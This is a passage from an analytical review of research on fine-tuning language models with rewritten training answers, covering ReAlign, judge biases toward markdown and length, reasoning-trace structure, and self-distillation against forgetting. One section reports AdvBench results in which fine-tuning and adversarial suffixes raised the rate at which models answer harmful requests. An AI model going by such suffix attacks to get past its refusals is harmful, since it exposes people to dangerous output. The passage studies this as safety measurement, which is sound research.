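They also sorted the wrong answers by type of mistake as they increased the amount of training data. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set of 7,500 problems. The hypothesis therefore describes style well but mathematics less well, since a model trained on a few examples formats its answers correctly and still gets many of them wrong.

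Researchers have since tried to pin down what "superficial" should mean. In 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed to count as superficial whatever a model can gain when only its output layer changes, and found that mathematical reasoning needs more than that. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object that this way of adapting a model is a poor one, giving low accuracy for the amount of information it uses. They measure that amount of information instead:

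$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P} \{\, \text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}$$

Here T is a task, δ the target score, θ the weights of a pretrained model and P a program that can use those weights. The complexity C is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches the target score. That program may be mostly a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of additional weights. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would need a very long program without the model need only a short one with it.

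Nobody can compute C exactly, but any program that reaches the target gives an upper limit on it. Before adaptation, the three models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) was enough to bring the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A program of roughly 151 kilobytes brought it to 78.4%, and much larger ones hardly improved on that. These results are consistent with the objection from Raghavendra and colleagues, because the last few percentage points can take far more information than the first fifty.

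However, a short program may encode more than layout. The shortest ones were mostly prompts, and a compressed prompt of a few hundred bytes can contain a worked example that shows both how to reason and how to lay out the answer. The finding supports the view that pretrained models need little new information to do well at a task, but it doesn't measure how much of that information is about format.

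*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) separates structure from content by giving OLMo-2-1B, a small base model, a fine-tuning stage that conveys only the structure of an answer. This was enough for the model to learn the structure, and its reasoning improved later, during reinforcement learning. According to the paper, larger models should need even less guidance on structure, but its experiments cover only this model.

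### What the "67% boost" amounts to

*Reformatted Alignment* uses the same hypothesis to explain one of its best-known results. Its abstract reports that 5% of the ReAlign data yields a 67% boost in general alignment ability on Alpaca, though both percentages are easy to misread.

The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13B on mixtures of original and rewritten Alpaca answers. The rewritten share was 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or "full". The paper gives "full" as 29.9%, the proportion of all Alpaca answers that ReAlign changed. The 5% must therefore also be a proportion of all 52,000 examples, which makes it about 2,600 answers, or a sixth of the roughly 15,500 that ReAlign rewrote.

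Rewriting everything that ReAlign would rewrite raised the composite score only slightly, from 5.17 to 5.44 on a ten-point scale. Rewriting a sixth of those answers achieved 67% of that gain, or about 0.18 points. The model also saw each of those 2,600 answers 20 times, because training made 20 passes through the Alpaca data.

The paper concludes that a model needs little data to learn style and format, but a model that has learned a format may not use it often. When only a sixth of the answers that ReAlign would rewrite have the new layout, a model that matched its training data would use the layout for about a sixth of such questions, and the improvement should be nearer to a sixth of the full gain than to two-thirds. Perhaps the model adopted the new layout more readily because it had been trained on similar ones in pretraining, or perhaps much of the 0.18 gain is noise from a single training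 run. Counting how many test answers used the new layout would help to decide between these explanations.

Knowledge scores, by contrast, kept rising as the share of rewritten answers grew. The facts that ReAlign retrieves from the web might explain this, since each additional rewritten answer can add new ones. Style alone would not explain the continued rise if a model learns style from the first few thousand examples.

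### Do the judges reward appearance?

All the chat scores come from model judges, so the gains may reflect how the answers look. In the readability test, people declared more ties than GPT-4 did. AlpacaEval gives further reason for doubt because GPT-3.5 both judged the answers and rewrote the training data. Win rates rose in all six AlpacaEval comparisons, but when Auto-J graded the same answers, scores rose in four, stayed the same in one and fell in one. Judges can favor text they wrote themselves, as *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports for models that judge answers about images. It is less certain whether they also favor answers from a model trained on their text.

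*Judging the Judges* (2026) provides the most direct measurement of a bias towards layout. Five model judges compared pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, the markup behind most headings, lists and bold text in chatbots. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the judges chose the markdown version between 73% and 97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time. Two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. For all five judges, this bias was larger than any bias towards longer answers or answers in a particular position. The sample is small, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of lists from that of bold text.

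A bias of that size could account for ReAlign's AlpacaEval gains even if the content did not improve. Suppose a judge prefers a formatted answer to an equally good plain one 75% of the time. If training leads a model to format an extra tenth of its answers, its win rate rises by 2.5 points. The six gains in the table range from 1.4 to 4.0 points. GPT-3.5 was not among the five judges, so the size of its bias is unknown, but even a moderate bias would matter for gains this small.

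Markdown alone can't explain why GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the less accurate mathematics answers 84.4% of the time, though, because Markdown had almost no effect on its judgments. A conversational tone or a fuller explanation may have influenced it instead. Human raters aren't a perfect check either. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites research in which rich formatting and fake references influenced people as well as models.

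Length can mislead judges in the same way. *MM-JudgeBias* finds that long-windedness sways its judges even more than the order of the answers does, and reward models, which score answers during preference training, also favour longer ones. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) took the 1,000 examples with the longest answers from standard datasets. Models trained on these consistently beat models trained on LIMA's hand-picked examples, which casts some doubt on the value of careful selection. Long answers may contain more to learn from, as the paper suggests, or they may teach a model to write at the length that judges favour.

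Length explains ReAlign's higher scores less well than layout does. Reformatting left the average answer length in No Robots unchanged and reduced it in Open-Platypus, yet scores rose after training on either dataset. However, a judge would be influenced by the length of the test answers, which may have changed even where the length of the training answers did not.

Open-Platypus had the largest gain in readability, but with LLaMA-2-13B it had the smallest gain in general quality, both in the composite and on Vicuna-Bench, the benchmark used for the readability test. This also counts against the idea that the judges scored only layout, since Open-Platypus should then have had the largest gain in quality too. Its high starting score may partly explain the small gain, since a model at 8.28 out of 10 has little room to improve.

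### Controls that would separate layout from content

Two tests could remove much of the uncertainty without training any new models. In the first, a program would strip the headings, list markers and bolding from both models' answers before the judge sees them. If the judge still preferred the ReAlign model's answers, something other than markup would have improved. In the second, experimenters would add markup to the original model's answers without changing the words, then count how often the judge prefers the formatted copy. That would measure the judge's bias on the same questions used for the comparison.

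Length needs a separate control. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) studies other biases only on pairs in which the rejected answer is at most twice as long as the chosen one. This excludes the worst mismatches but still allows large differences. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois and colleagues fit a regression to estimate how much the difference in length contributes to the judge's choice, then report the win rate the model would have if the difference were zero. ReAlign's win rates come from the original AlpacaEval, without this correction. Neither length control removes a preference for lists or headings, so experimenters would have to combine either one with the stripped answers.

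The cleanest way to test layout in training would be to use a program instead of a rewriter to add the new layout to the existing answers, leaving their wording unchanged. The comparison would also need a dataset in which only the wording changes. ReAlign's version without web search is a step in this direction, and it did not improve the composite score for Open-Platypus. Several training runs on each dataset would show whether gains as small as ReAlign's are larger than the noise.

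The exam and reasoning benchmarks don't need a preference judge, because their answers are either right or wrong. On these benchmarks, reformatting Open-Platypus without search results still brought a gain of about one point. That gain can't come from a judge's taste in formatting, but it could come from corrections the rewriter made while reformatting, or from chance.

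## Why structured solutions can improve mathematical reasoning

*Reformatted Alignment* reports its largest gains in mathematics, where scores don't depend on a judge's preferences. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B on GSM8K or MATH, which have about 7,500 training problems each, and tested every model on both benchmarks. They used GPT-3.5 to rewrite every solution in ReAlign's five-part mathematics layout.

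| Model and training data (original → ReAlign) | GSM8K test, % | MATH test, % |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B, GSM8K | 46.77 → 56.63 | 5.02 → 5.46 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, MATH | 14.48 → 25.17 | 6.14 → 7.14 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 57.62 → 62.47 | 7.68 → 9.02 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 28.35 → 38.21 | 13.18 → 15.30 |

All eight scores rose. After training on the reformatted version of GSM8K, LLaMA-2-13B solved 130 more of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems, a far larger gain than the choice of test problems could produce by chance.

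It is less clear how much scores vary between training runs. For Mistral-7B trained and tested on GSM8K, the score rises from 57.62% to 62.47% in the main results, but from 61.25% to 68.16% in the paper's later analysis. The paper doesn't explain the difference. If the figures come from separate runs, the same data produced scores almost six points apart, about as large as the gain itself.

The scoring rule also adds some uncertainty. The evaluation compared the last number in each response with the correct answer. In the three-digit problem, the original solution ends with the correct answer, 112, but ReAlign's version ends by restating that 112 integers "less than 500" have a repeated digit. The rule would take 500 as the answer and mark it wrong. A change of layout can therefore raise or lower a score even when the mathematics is the same.

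Answer format may matter most for the models trained on MATH. LLaMA-2-13B solves 46.77% of GSM8K after training on GSM8K but only 14.48% after training on MATH, although MATH is harder. Some of the solutions marked wrong may reach the correct answer but end with a different number. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) found a similar effect in a small Qwen model, whose accuracy rose closely with how often it put its answer in the expected box. But on three of the benchmarks, accuracy kept rising after the use of boxes levelled off, so a better answer format explained much of the improvement but probably not all of it.

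### Intermediate results, length and added reasoning

If the gain is more than an effect of scoring, there are three main explanations for it. One is that ordered steps give the model better intermediate results to work from. A model writes each step s with the question q and all its earlier steps in view, so the probability of a whole solution with final answer a is

$$p(s_1, \dots, s_k, a \mid q) = p(s_1 \mid q)\, p(s_2 \mid q, s_1) \cdots p(a \mid q, s_1, \dots, s_k)$$

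In the bookshop problem, a model that has written 100, 90 and 90 has only one addition left. Small improvements in each step also compound. If a model gets each of four steps right 83% of the time, it gets all four right 47% of the time. Raising the rate per step to 87% raises the overall rate to 57%, which is roughly LLaMA-2-13B's gain. But the original GSM8K solutions already show intermediate results. ReAlign numbers them and puts an analysis in front, so this explanation holds only if those changes make the steps more reliable.

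Another explanation is that structured solutions are longer. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so a longer solution allows more computation before the final answer. ReAlign's GSM8K solutions are two and a half times as long as the originals.

The gain may also come from reasoning that GPT-3.5 added while rewriting, as in distillation.

### Explanations without ReAlign's layout

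To test these possibilities, the researchers had GPT-3.5 explain each solution step by step, with a reason for every calculation but without ReAlign's layout. The table uses the higher pair of GSM8K figures for Mistral-7B because they come from the same analysis.

| Training and test data | Version | Average tokens | LLaMA-2-13B, % | Mistral-7B, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Original | 131 | 46.77 | 61.25 |
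| GSM8K | Explanations | 342 | 48.60 | 53.37 |
| GSM8K | ReAlign | 328 | 56.63 | 68.16 |
| MATH | Original | 244 | 6.14 | 13.18 |
| MATH | Explanations | 294 | 7.30 | 13.94 |
| MATH | ReAlign | 375 | 7.14 | 15.30 |

On GSM8K, the explanations are slightly longer than ReAlign's solutions and also come from GPT-3.5, yet they help LLaMA-2-13B much less and make Mistral-7B worse. Therefore, neither length nor GPT-3.5's reasoning is enough to produce ReAlign's gain.

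The results on MATH support the layout less. With LLaMA-2-13B, the explanations beat ReAlign by 0.16 points, or eight problems out of 5,000. That gap is too small to show that explanations are better, but ReAlign shows no advantage here either, despite its longer solutions.

The control is also structured. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 a numbered list as its example, so the experiment compares two kinds of ordered solution. ReAlign's layout keeps the calculations short and lists the reasons separately, while the example explanation surrounds each calculation with commentary, including a whole paragraph on halving 48. Shorter calculations might make intermediate results easier to use, but the experiment doesn't isolate this difference.

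Scoring may also have put the explanations at a disadvantage. The example explanation for MATH concludes that there are "4 rows of 8 people". The correct answer is 4, but the last number is 8. A model that learned to end its solutions this way would lose points even when its reasoning was correct. The GSM8K example ends on the right number, so it is unclear how much of the poor GSM8K result this could explain.

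*Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation* (2025) gives further evidence that a rewriter's ability doesn't limit the gain. In one experiment, a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, rewrote solutions to competition problems. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model trained on them then outperformed the rewriter and improved on its own earlier results. However, the experiment has no comparison with the unrewritten solutions, so the improvement may have come from the new problems and the original reasoning rather than the rewriting. Other pipelines add reasoning on purpose. *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025) prompts the rewriter to add detail about the calculation where a solution lacks it, so gains from that data are not evidence that layout helps.

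Rewording alone may also help. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemma-2-27B-IT paraphrase the human solutions in MATH, with instructions to keep them correct and add no details. Training on the paraphrases instead of the originals raised accuracy on 500 test problems from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma-2-9B. Gemma-2-9B also did better with the paraphrases than with correct solutions that Gemma-2-27B-IT wrote itself (34%).

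The researchers attribute this to wording that is closer to what the model would write. But perplexity fell only slightly, from 3.996 to 3.873, and they report the best accuracy reached during training, which favours checkpoints that scored well by chance. Familiar wording could still account for part of ReAlign's gain over the original human solutions. It doesn't easily explain ReAlign's lead over the explanations, since GPT-3.5 worded both.

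### Are formats that suit people best for models?

*Reformatted Alignment* concludes that "human value" is the most important principle in designing formats, meaning that formats people find easier to understand also lead to better performance. It bases this on comparing three ReAlign layouts on GSM8K. The standard layout combines words and calculations, the second separates them, and the third puts markers around equations, as in `<<1+2=3>>`.

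| GSM8K training data | LLaMA-2-13B, % | Mistral-7B, % |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.77 | 61.25 |
| ReAlign, words and calculations separated | 55.57 | 62.09 |
| ReAlign, equation markers | 57.01 | 63.61 |
| ReAlign, standard | 56.63 | 68.16 |

For LLaMA-2-13B, the version with markers beats the standard layout by only five problems. All three layouts score within 1.5 points of one another and well above the original, so the choice of layout hardly matters for this model. For Mistral-7B, the standard layout leads clearly at 68.16%, but its score is 62.47% in the paper's main results, which would put it behind the version with markers.

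The paper also does not test which mathematics layout people find easiest to read. The researchers assume that markers make equations less intuitive, which is plausible, but the original GSM8K solutions contain the same markers.

Later studies that measured both readability and accuracy contradict the claim. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) compares models trained on four kinds of reasoning trace, the written reasoning that precedes an answer. Long traces from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, gave the highest accuracy, but people rated them the hardest to predict and understand. Summaries and explanations of those traces were easier to follow but gave lower accuracy. Correct traces generated by an algorithm were the easiest to follow and helped the models least. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) compares the same four kinds and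 reports an average cognitive load of 4.59 out of 5 for the R1 traces. A readable format may still be worth having for readers' sake, but it doesn't reliably indicate which data will train a model well.

### Varying structure and correctness separately

Later experiments edit the training solutions directly to separate the effect of how the reasoning is arranged from the effect of whether it is correct. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) started with 4,618 correct solutions by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, long traces in which the model checks its work, abandons dead ends and tries again. They changed either the content of the steps or their logical sequence, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. The scores below are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

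| Training traces | Average accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| None (model before fine-tuning) | 56.7 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| All words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| 100% of digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the written solution | 49.5 |
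| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 |

Disrupting the sequence of steps removed the whole benefit of training, while most content errors removed less than half of it. Length can't explain this difference, because the traces with replaced steps were about as long as the originals, and the model trained on shuffled steps wrote longer answers than the one trained on correct traces. More than 92% of the shuffled-step model's answers opened with a phrase such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider, so it had learned the phrases of self-correction without the reasoning that makes them useful.

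The smaller differences in the table are uncertain. One of the four benchmarks, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, and three of those problems account for most of the gap between correct traces and traces with wrong answers.

The paper's conclusion that structure matters and content hardly does is also too strong, as the digit experiment shows. When 70% of digits are replaced at random, the correct digit still appears 37% of the time (the 30% left unchanged, plus a tenth of the 70% replaced), and each wrong digit appears 7% of the time. A model that learns these frequencies and writes the most likely digit will still be correct. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely and accuracy collapses. Random errors are therefore much less harmful when the correct content is still the most common choice than when they remove it.

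Chandra and colleagues found the same limit with whole solutions. They sampled solutions from Gemma-2-27B-IT and sorted them by whether the final answer was right. Trained on 594 GSM8K examples of each kind, Gemma-2-2B reached 29% with human solutions, 38% with model solutions that had right answers and 40% with model solutions that had wrong ones. But a wrong final answer often follows mostly sound reasoning. The researchers inspected ten of the wrong-answer solutions and found only minor problems in six. Of ten solutions with right answers, four were fundamentally flawed.

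They then asked Gemma-2-27B-IT for solutions that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas. On MATH, Gemma-2-2B scored 23% after training on correct model-written solutions, 18% when a quarter of the solutions were flawed, and 8% when all were, which is below the 12% it scored before any fine-tuning. The flawed solutions were about as predictable to the model as the correct ones, so familiar wording did not make up for bad reasoning. Correctness also mattered on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, where Gemma-2-2B scored 36% after training on correct solutions and 16% after training on wrong ones.

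Reinforcement learning can make up for poor content in fine-tuning data. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* inserted realistic errors into GSM8K solutions and carried them through to the end. After fine-tuning alone, OLMo-2-1B got at least one right answer in two attempts on 43.61% of problems when trained on correct data, and on 13.80% when every training example was corrupted. Reinforcement learning on correct answers then brought both models to about 60%.

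The same study also fine-tuned the model on eight short examples that had the right form but false arithmetic, such as giving 26 as the sum of 655 and 115. After reinforcement learning, this model reached 69.30%, compared with 60.71% for one first fine-tuned on the full set of correct solutions and 35.00% for one with no fine-tuning stage. Eight examples with correct arithmetic led to only 60.93%. False arithmetic is unlikely to teach better than correct arithmetic, so the gap between the two sets of eight suggests that results vary considerably between runs. The test counts an answer only if it follows four hash signs, so part of the gain from such examples may come from the model learning to put its answer there.

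Other work changes the reasoning only after the model has written it. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) shuffled Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's own correct GSM8K solutions and had the model answer from them. The model kept 82.1% of its accuracy when whole steps were shuffled and 14.6% when individual tokens were shuffled. A Qwen model kept 67.1% with shuffled steps, and most of its errors came from continuing the numbered list instead of answering. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) also reports that reasoning models can extract answers from sparse, shuffled traces.

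This doesn't contradict the damage from shuffled training data, because reading off an answer is easier than working one out. According to *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), models of 3 to 32 billion parameters can use intermediate steps while writing a solution, but afterwards they tend to take the answer from an explicit final statement. ReAlign's mathematics layout states the result twice at the end, which might help a model finish on the right answer, though none of ReAlign's controls tests this.

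### Does the effect hold for current reasoning models?

None of these studies repeats ReAlign's comparison on a current reasoning model. The effect would probably be smaller, because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes that a better layout could prevent. ReAlign's largest gains came from base models that solved about half of GSM8K or less. Chandra and colleagues found limited gains on GSM8K and MATH for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which already solved 69% and 53% of the problems without fine-tuning.

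Training on tidy solutions can lower accuracy. Li, Cao and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on conventional short solutions, and its accuracy on 500 MATH problems fell from 84.8% to 70.4%. Training on the long QwQ traces raised it to 89.2%. The two sets differ in length, source and reasoning style, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of layout, but one of the paper's examples shows that a well-organized solution can still be wrong. The problem is to count the integers for which an expression with logarithms is a real number. The short solution has six numbered steps with headings and a conclusion, much like a ReAlign solution. Its fourth step contradicts its first, and it resolves the conflict by ignoring one of the conditions. It arrives at 100, but the correct answer is 901.

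In these experiments, "structure" means the logical connections between steps, which Li, Cao and colleagues disrupted. ReAlign mostly changes headings, numbering and where the explanation appears. The experiments therefore support keeping steps in a sensible order when rewriting a solution, but they don't show that headings or numbered lists improve reasoning.

Fine-tuning on rewritten answers can also cause a reasoning model to stop writing out its reasoning, because most instruction datasets contain final answers without reasoning traces. This risk didn't arise for the base models of 2024. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) studies the problem in four small reasoning models and examines two remedies, adding traces written by a teacher model and changing which tokens count towards the training loss. A ReAlign-style rewrite improves the visible answer but adds no trace, so an experimenter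 would have to check that a reasoning model still writes out its reasoning before attributing any gain to the new layout.

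## Rewriting answers in the model's own words to limit forgetting

Fine-tuning can cause a language model to lose abilities and behaviours that nobody meant to remove, such as writing out its reasoning or refusing harmful requests. Researchers call this forgetting. *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Yang, Pang and colleagues, 2024) attributes it to the distribution gap, the difference between the answers in the training data and the answers the model would give before training. On this hypothesis, unfamiliar answers force large changes to the model's weights, which damage behaviour unrelated to the new task. The proposed remedy is to have the model rewrite the answers in its own words and then train it on the rewritten answers.

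### The gradient for a single token

To predict a token, a model computes a score, or logit, z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

If the next token of the training answer is y, the loss at that position is −ln p_y. Its derivatives with respect to the logits are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y} = p_y - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = p_j \quad (j \neq y)$$

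Training moves each logit against its derivative, so it raises the training token's logit in proportion to 1 − p_y and lowers the other logits by the same total.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives a probability of 0.05 to the first token of a reference answer and 0.5 to the first token of its own version. The gradients are −0.95 and −0.5, so the gradient is almost twice as large for the unfamiliar token. Raising that token's probability to 0.95 also takes a larger change in the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), of 5.9 compared with 2.9 for the familiar token.

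The weights that produce these logits also produce the model's answers to everything else, so a large update could cause forgetting. The algebra doesn't prove that it will, because changing weights that matter only for the new task would do no harm, however large the change. Even a small change to other weights might do a lot of harm.

Familiar answers may also teach less, because the gradient shrinks towards zero as p_y approaches 1. If the training tokens come from the model's own distribution, the average gradient is zero from the start:

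$$\sum_y p_y \left(p_j - \mathbf{1}[y=j]\right) = p_j - p_j = 0$$

Here **1**[y = j] equals 1 when y is token j and 0 otherwise. So a model whose weights have not yet changed learns nothing on average from unfiltered samples of its own answers. Anything it learns from rewritten answers must come from the reference answer that guided the rewriting or from a check that removed bad attempts.

### Self-distillation fine-tuning

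The method of Yang and colleagues, self-distillation fine-tuning, has three steps. First, the model receives each question q with its reference answer r and writes its own version:

$$\tilde r \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid q, r)$$

Next, a simple check determines which version to keep. For mathematics, a program extracts the final answer from the rewrite and restores the original if their answers differ. The model then undergoes ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the resulting dataset.

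ReAlign gives a separate rewriter a description of the layout to produce. Here, the model being trained does the rewriting without a specified layout. The prompt instructs it to use the reference answer "as a guide" and write its own response, so it can also change the content. Some rewrites may therefore be closer to new answers than to reformatted ones.

Most of the experiments use Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model, and LoRA. Rewriting the answers lowered performance on the target task little or not at all. Training on OpenFunctions, a dataset of requests that call for software functions, raised the score from 19.6% to 34.8% with the original answers and to 36.6% with the rewritten ones. (All the published scores are multiples of 1/112, so the difference is probably two test requests.) On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 29.4% to 31.9% with the originals and 34.4% with the rewrites. With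 the coding dataset MagiCoder, the model trained on rewrites solved one fewer problem out of 164 than the model trained on originals.

The benefit was larger on tasks outside the training data. Fine-tuning on the original OpenFunctions answers reduced GSM8K accuracy from 29.4% to 21.5%, while fine-tuning on the rewritten answers reduced it only to 29.1%. Rewriting prevented only part of the loss after training on MagiCoder, where the OpenFunctions score fell from 19.6% to 3.6% with the original answers and to 8.0% with the rewritten ones. Scores on general knowledge benchmarks hardly changed with either kind of data.

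Chat quality fell furthest. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 66.0% of the time. Training on GSM8K reduced this to 23.4%, while training on the rewritten version gave 66.7%. Style probably explains part of that difference, because GSM8K solutions are terse, and a model that learns to answer every question tersely will do badly with a judge that favours fuller answers. The high win rate after rewriting shows that the model kept its chat style, but it is weaker evidence about the content of its answers.

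### What happened to refusals

Yang and colleagues also tested whether models refuse the harmful requests in the AdvBench benchmark. They gave each request once unchanged and once with an adversarial suffix, which is text designed to stop the model from refusing. They report the percentage of safe responses, and the table shows the attack success rate, which is 100 minus that percentage.

| Fine-tuning data (original → rewritten) | Plain requests, % | With adversarial suffix, % |
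|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 0.2 | 11.2 |
| OpenFunctions | 1.7 → 0.8 | 12.7 → 5.6 |
| GSM8K | 17.9 → 12.9 | 45.2 → 34.4 |
| MagiCoder | 3.3 → 2.1 | 16.3 → 11.3 |
| Alpaca | 13.5 → 3.8 | 47.3 → 13.8 |
| Dolly | 18.3 → 3.7 | 73.5 → 27.3 |
| LIMA | 18.7 → 5.6 | 41.9 → 21.9 |
| OpenHermes | 8.5 → 4.0 | 38.5 → 12.5 |

In all 14 comparisons, rewriting lowered the share of harmful requests that the model answered. With Alpaca and Dolly, two general instruction datasets, it prevented roughly three-quarters of the rise that fine-tuning caused on plain requests. With GSM8K, a mathematics dataset, it prevented less than a third, and the model still answered 12.9% of plain harmful requests, compared with 0.2% before fine-tuning. One possible reason is that rewritten mathematics answers can fail the check, in which case the original wording is kept.

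The pattern held in the three other set-ups the researchers tried. When they trained all the weights on GSM8K instead of using LoRA, rewriting reduced the rate with suffixes from 62.7% to 36.5%. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on OpenFunctions, it reduced the rate on plain requests from 11.2% to 7.9%, which was still above the model's starting rate of 4.4%.

The scoring method may exaggerate the benefit of self-rewriting. A program counted every response without a standard refusal phrase as unsafe. Ordinary fine-tuning changes how a model writes, so the model might refuse in words that the program doesn't recognise. Self-rewriting preserves the model's original style, including its refusal phrases. The keyword counts therefore can't show whether self-rewriting preserves the model's tendency to refuse or just the expected wording. AdvBench and a fixed set of suffixes are also a narrow test,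 as the paper acknowledges.

A further experiment varied the share of rewritten answers in the training data. As the share rose, the model's weights changed less, its responses stayed closer to those it gave before training, and its scores improved on mathematics, safety and chat. This graded effect is better evidence than a single comparison of all-original with all-rewritten data. But the researchers measured the similarity of responses on AdvBench, the safety benchmark itself. A model that had refused nearly every request on it will necessarily give different responses once it stops refusing, so the correlation between similarity and safety partly follows from how similarity was measured.

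### The model's own answer first

Rewriting is unnecessary when a model can already solve the problem. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) therefore let the model try each mathematics problem ten times without help. If any attempts are correct, they keep one at random. If all ten fail, they show the model an expert's reference solution and give it ten more attempts, telling it to read the solution and then solve the problem in its own way. If those fail too, they add the reference solution to the dataset unchanged.

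For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 56% of about 48,000 examples used the model's unaided answer, 34% used a guided retelling and 10% used the expert's text. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the shares were 60%, 24% and 16%. Only the retellings are rewrites of an existing answer, so most of the new dataset is closer to self-training than to reformatting.

Asking a model to explain a hard solution in its own words also doesn't make the solution much more like what it would have written alone. On the problems that Qwen solved unaided, the average log-probability of a response was −184 for the expert's text and −83 for the model's own. On the problems where it needed guidance, retelling the expert's solution raised the average only from −281 to −259. These figures appear to be totals over whole responses, so short responses tend to score higher, but the difference between the two gains is large.

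Training on the combined data still helped. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen scored 21.7% before fine-tuning, 23.2% after training on the expert solutions and 30.3% after training on the new dataset. For Llama, the expert solutions reduced accuracy from 15.4% to 11.4%, while the new dataset raised it to 19.1%.

Zhao and colleagues combine this with dynamic fine-tuning, which multiplies each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token. In the earlier illustration, the push on the unfamiliar token would fall from 0.95 to 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05, and the push on the familiar one from 0.5 to 0.25, so the familiar token would have the larger effect. Dynamic fine-tuning on the original expert solutions raised Qwen's accuracy from 23.2% to 36.6%, a larger gain than the new data alone produced. Combining the two raised it to 42.0%. Limiting the effect of unlikely tokens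 thus seems to help, as the hypothesis predicts, but rewriting is only one way to do it. All of these tests are in mathematics, so they don't measure forgetting in other areas.

### Training the rewriter and merging its answers

A rewrite can be natural for a model that has just read the reference answer and still be unlikely for one that sees only the question. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, argue that this limits earlier methods, because the model trains with the question alone in view. They address it by training the rewriter itself with reinforcement learning. A LoRA adapter on the original model produces ten candidate rewrites for each problem, and each receives the reward

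$$R = R_{\text{task}}\,(1 + \lambda_1 R_{\text{familiar}} + \lambda_2 R_{\text{diverse}})$$

R_task is 1 if the final answer is right and a second model, DeepSeek-V3.2, accepts the reasoning, and 0 otherwise. A wrong rewrite therefore gets no reward, even if it sounds natural. R_familiar is higher when the rewrite has lower perplexity under the original model given only the question. R_diverse is higher when a candidate differs in meaning from the other correct ones, to discourage the rewriter from using a single template. After this training, the rewriter produces one version of each answer. If that version fails the R_task test, the original answer is used instead.

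*RAFT* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has the model rewrite each answer and controls quality by keeping a rewrite only if its numerical representation is similar enough to that of the original. A second model then merges the original and the rewrite several times, and several judges pick the merged version most consistent with the original. Training on the result includes an additional loss that keeps the model close to its earlier version on answers it generates during training.

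The table compares these methods on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which both studies tested. Each cell gives the scores before fine-tuning, after ordinary fine-tuning and after the method. The first three rows come from Wang and colleagues, who trained on mathematics and measured general ability with exam and knowledge benchmarks. The last row comes from Li and colleagues, who trained on five subject areas and measured general ability with MS-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with answers graded by language models.

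| Method | Target task, % | General ability, % | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation fine-tuning | 18.9 / 21.8 / 19.8 | 45.2 / 37.3 / 40.3 | One rewrite and check per answer |
| *Mind the Gap* | 18.9 / 21.8 / 20.3 | 45.2 / 37.3 / 40.4 | Up to 20 attempts per problem in the original study |
| Trained rewriter | 18.9 / 21.8 / 21.1 | 45.2 / 37.3 / 43.2 | 38.2 GPU-hours to train the rewriter and 1.5 to build the data, against 5.8 for fine-tuning |
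| RAFT | 7.3 / 15.1 / 16.5 | 46.0 / 36.8 / 40.1 | Rewriting, repeated merging, several judges and generation during training |

On the mathematics data, ordinary fine-tuning lowered general ability by eight points. The two prompt-based methods prevented about three points of that loss, but they also lost more than half of the gain on the target task. The trained rewriter prevented about six points and kept most of the gain. Training it takes a lot of resources for a single dataset, but it can be reused. The rewriter trained only on mathematics also rewrote medical questions, and the fine-tuned model then scored 63.9% on the medical test and 43.2% on general ability, compared with 64.8% and 35.6% after ordinary fine-tuning.

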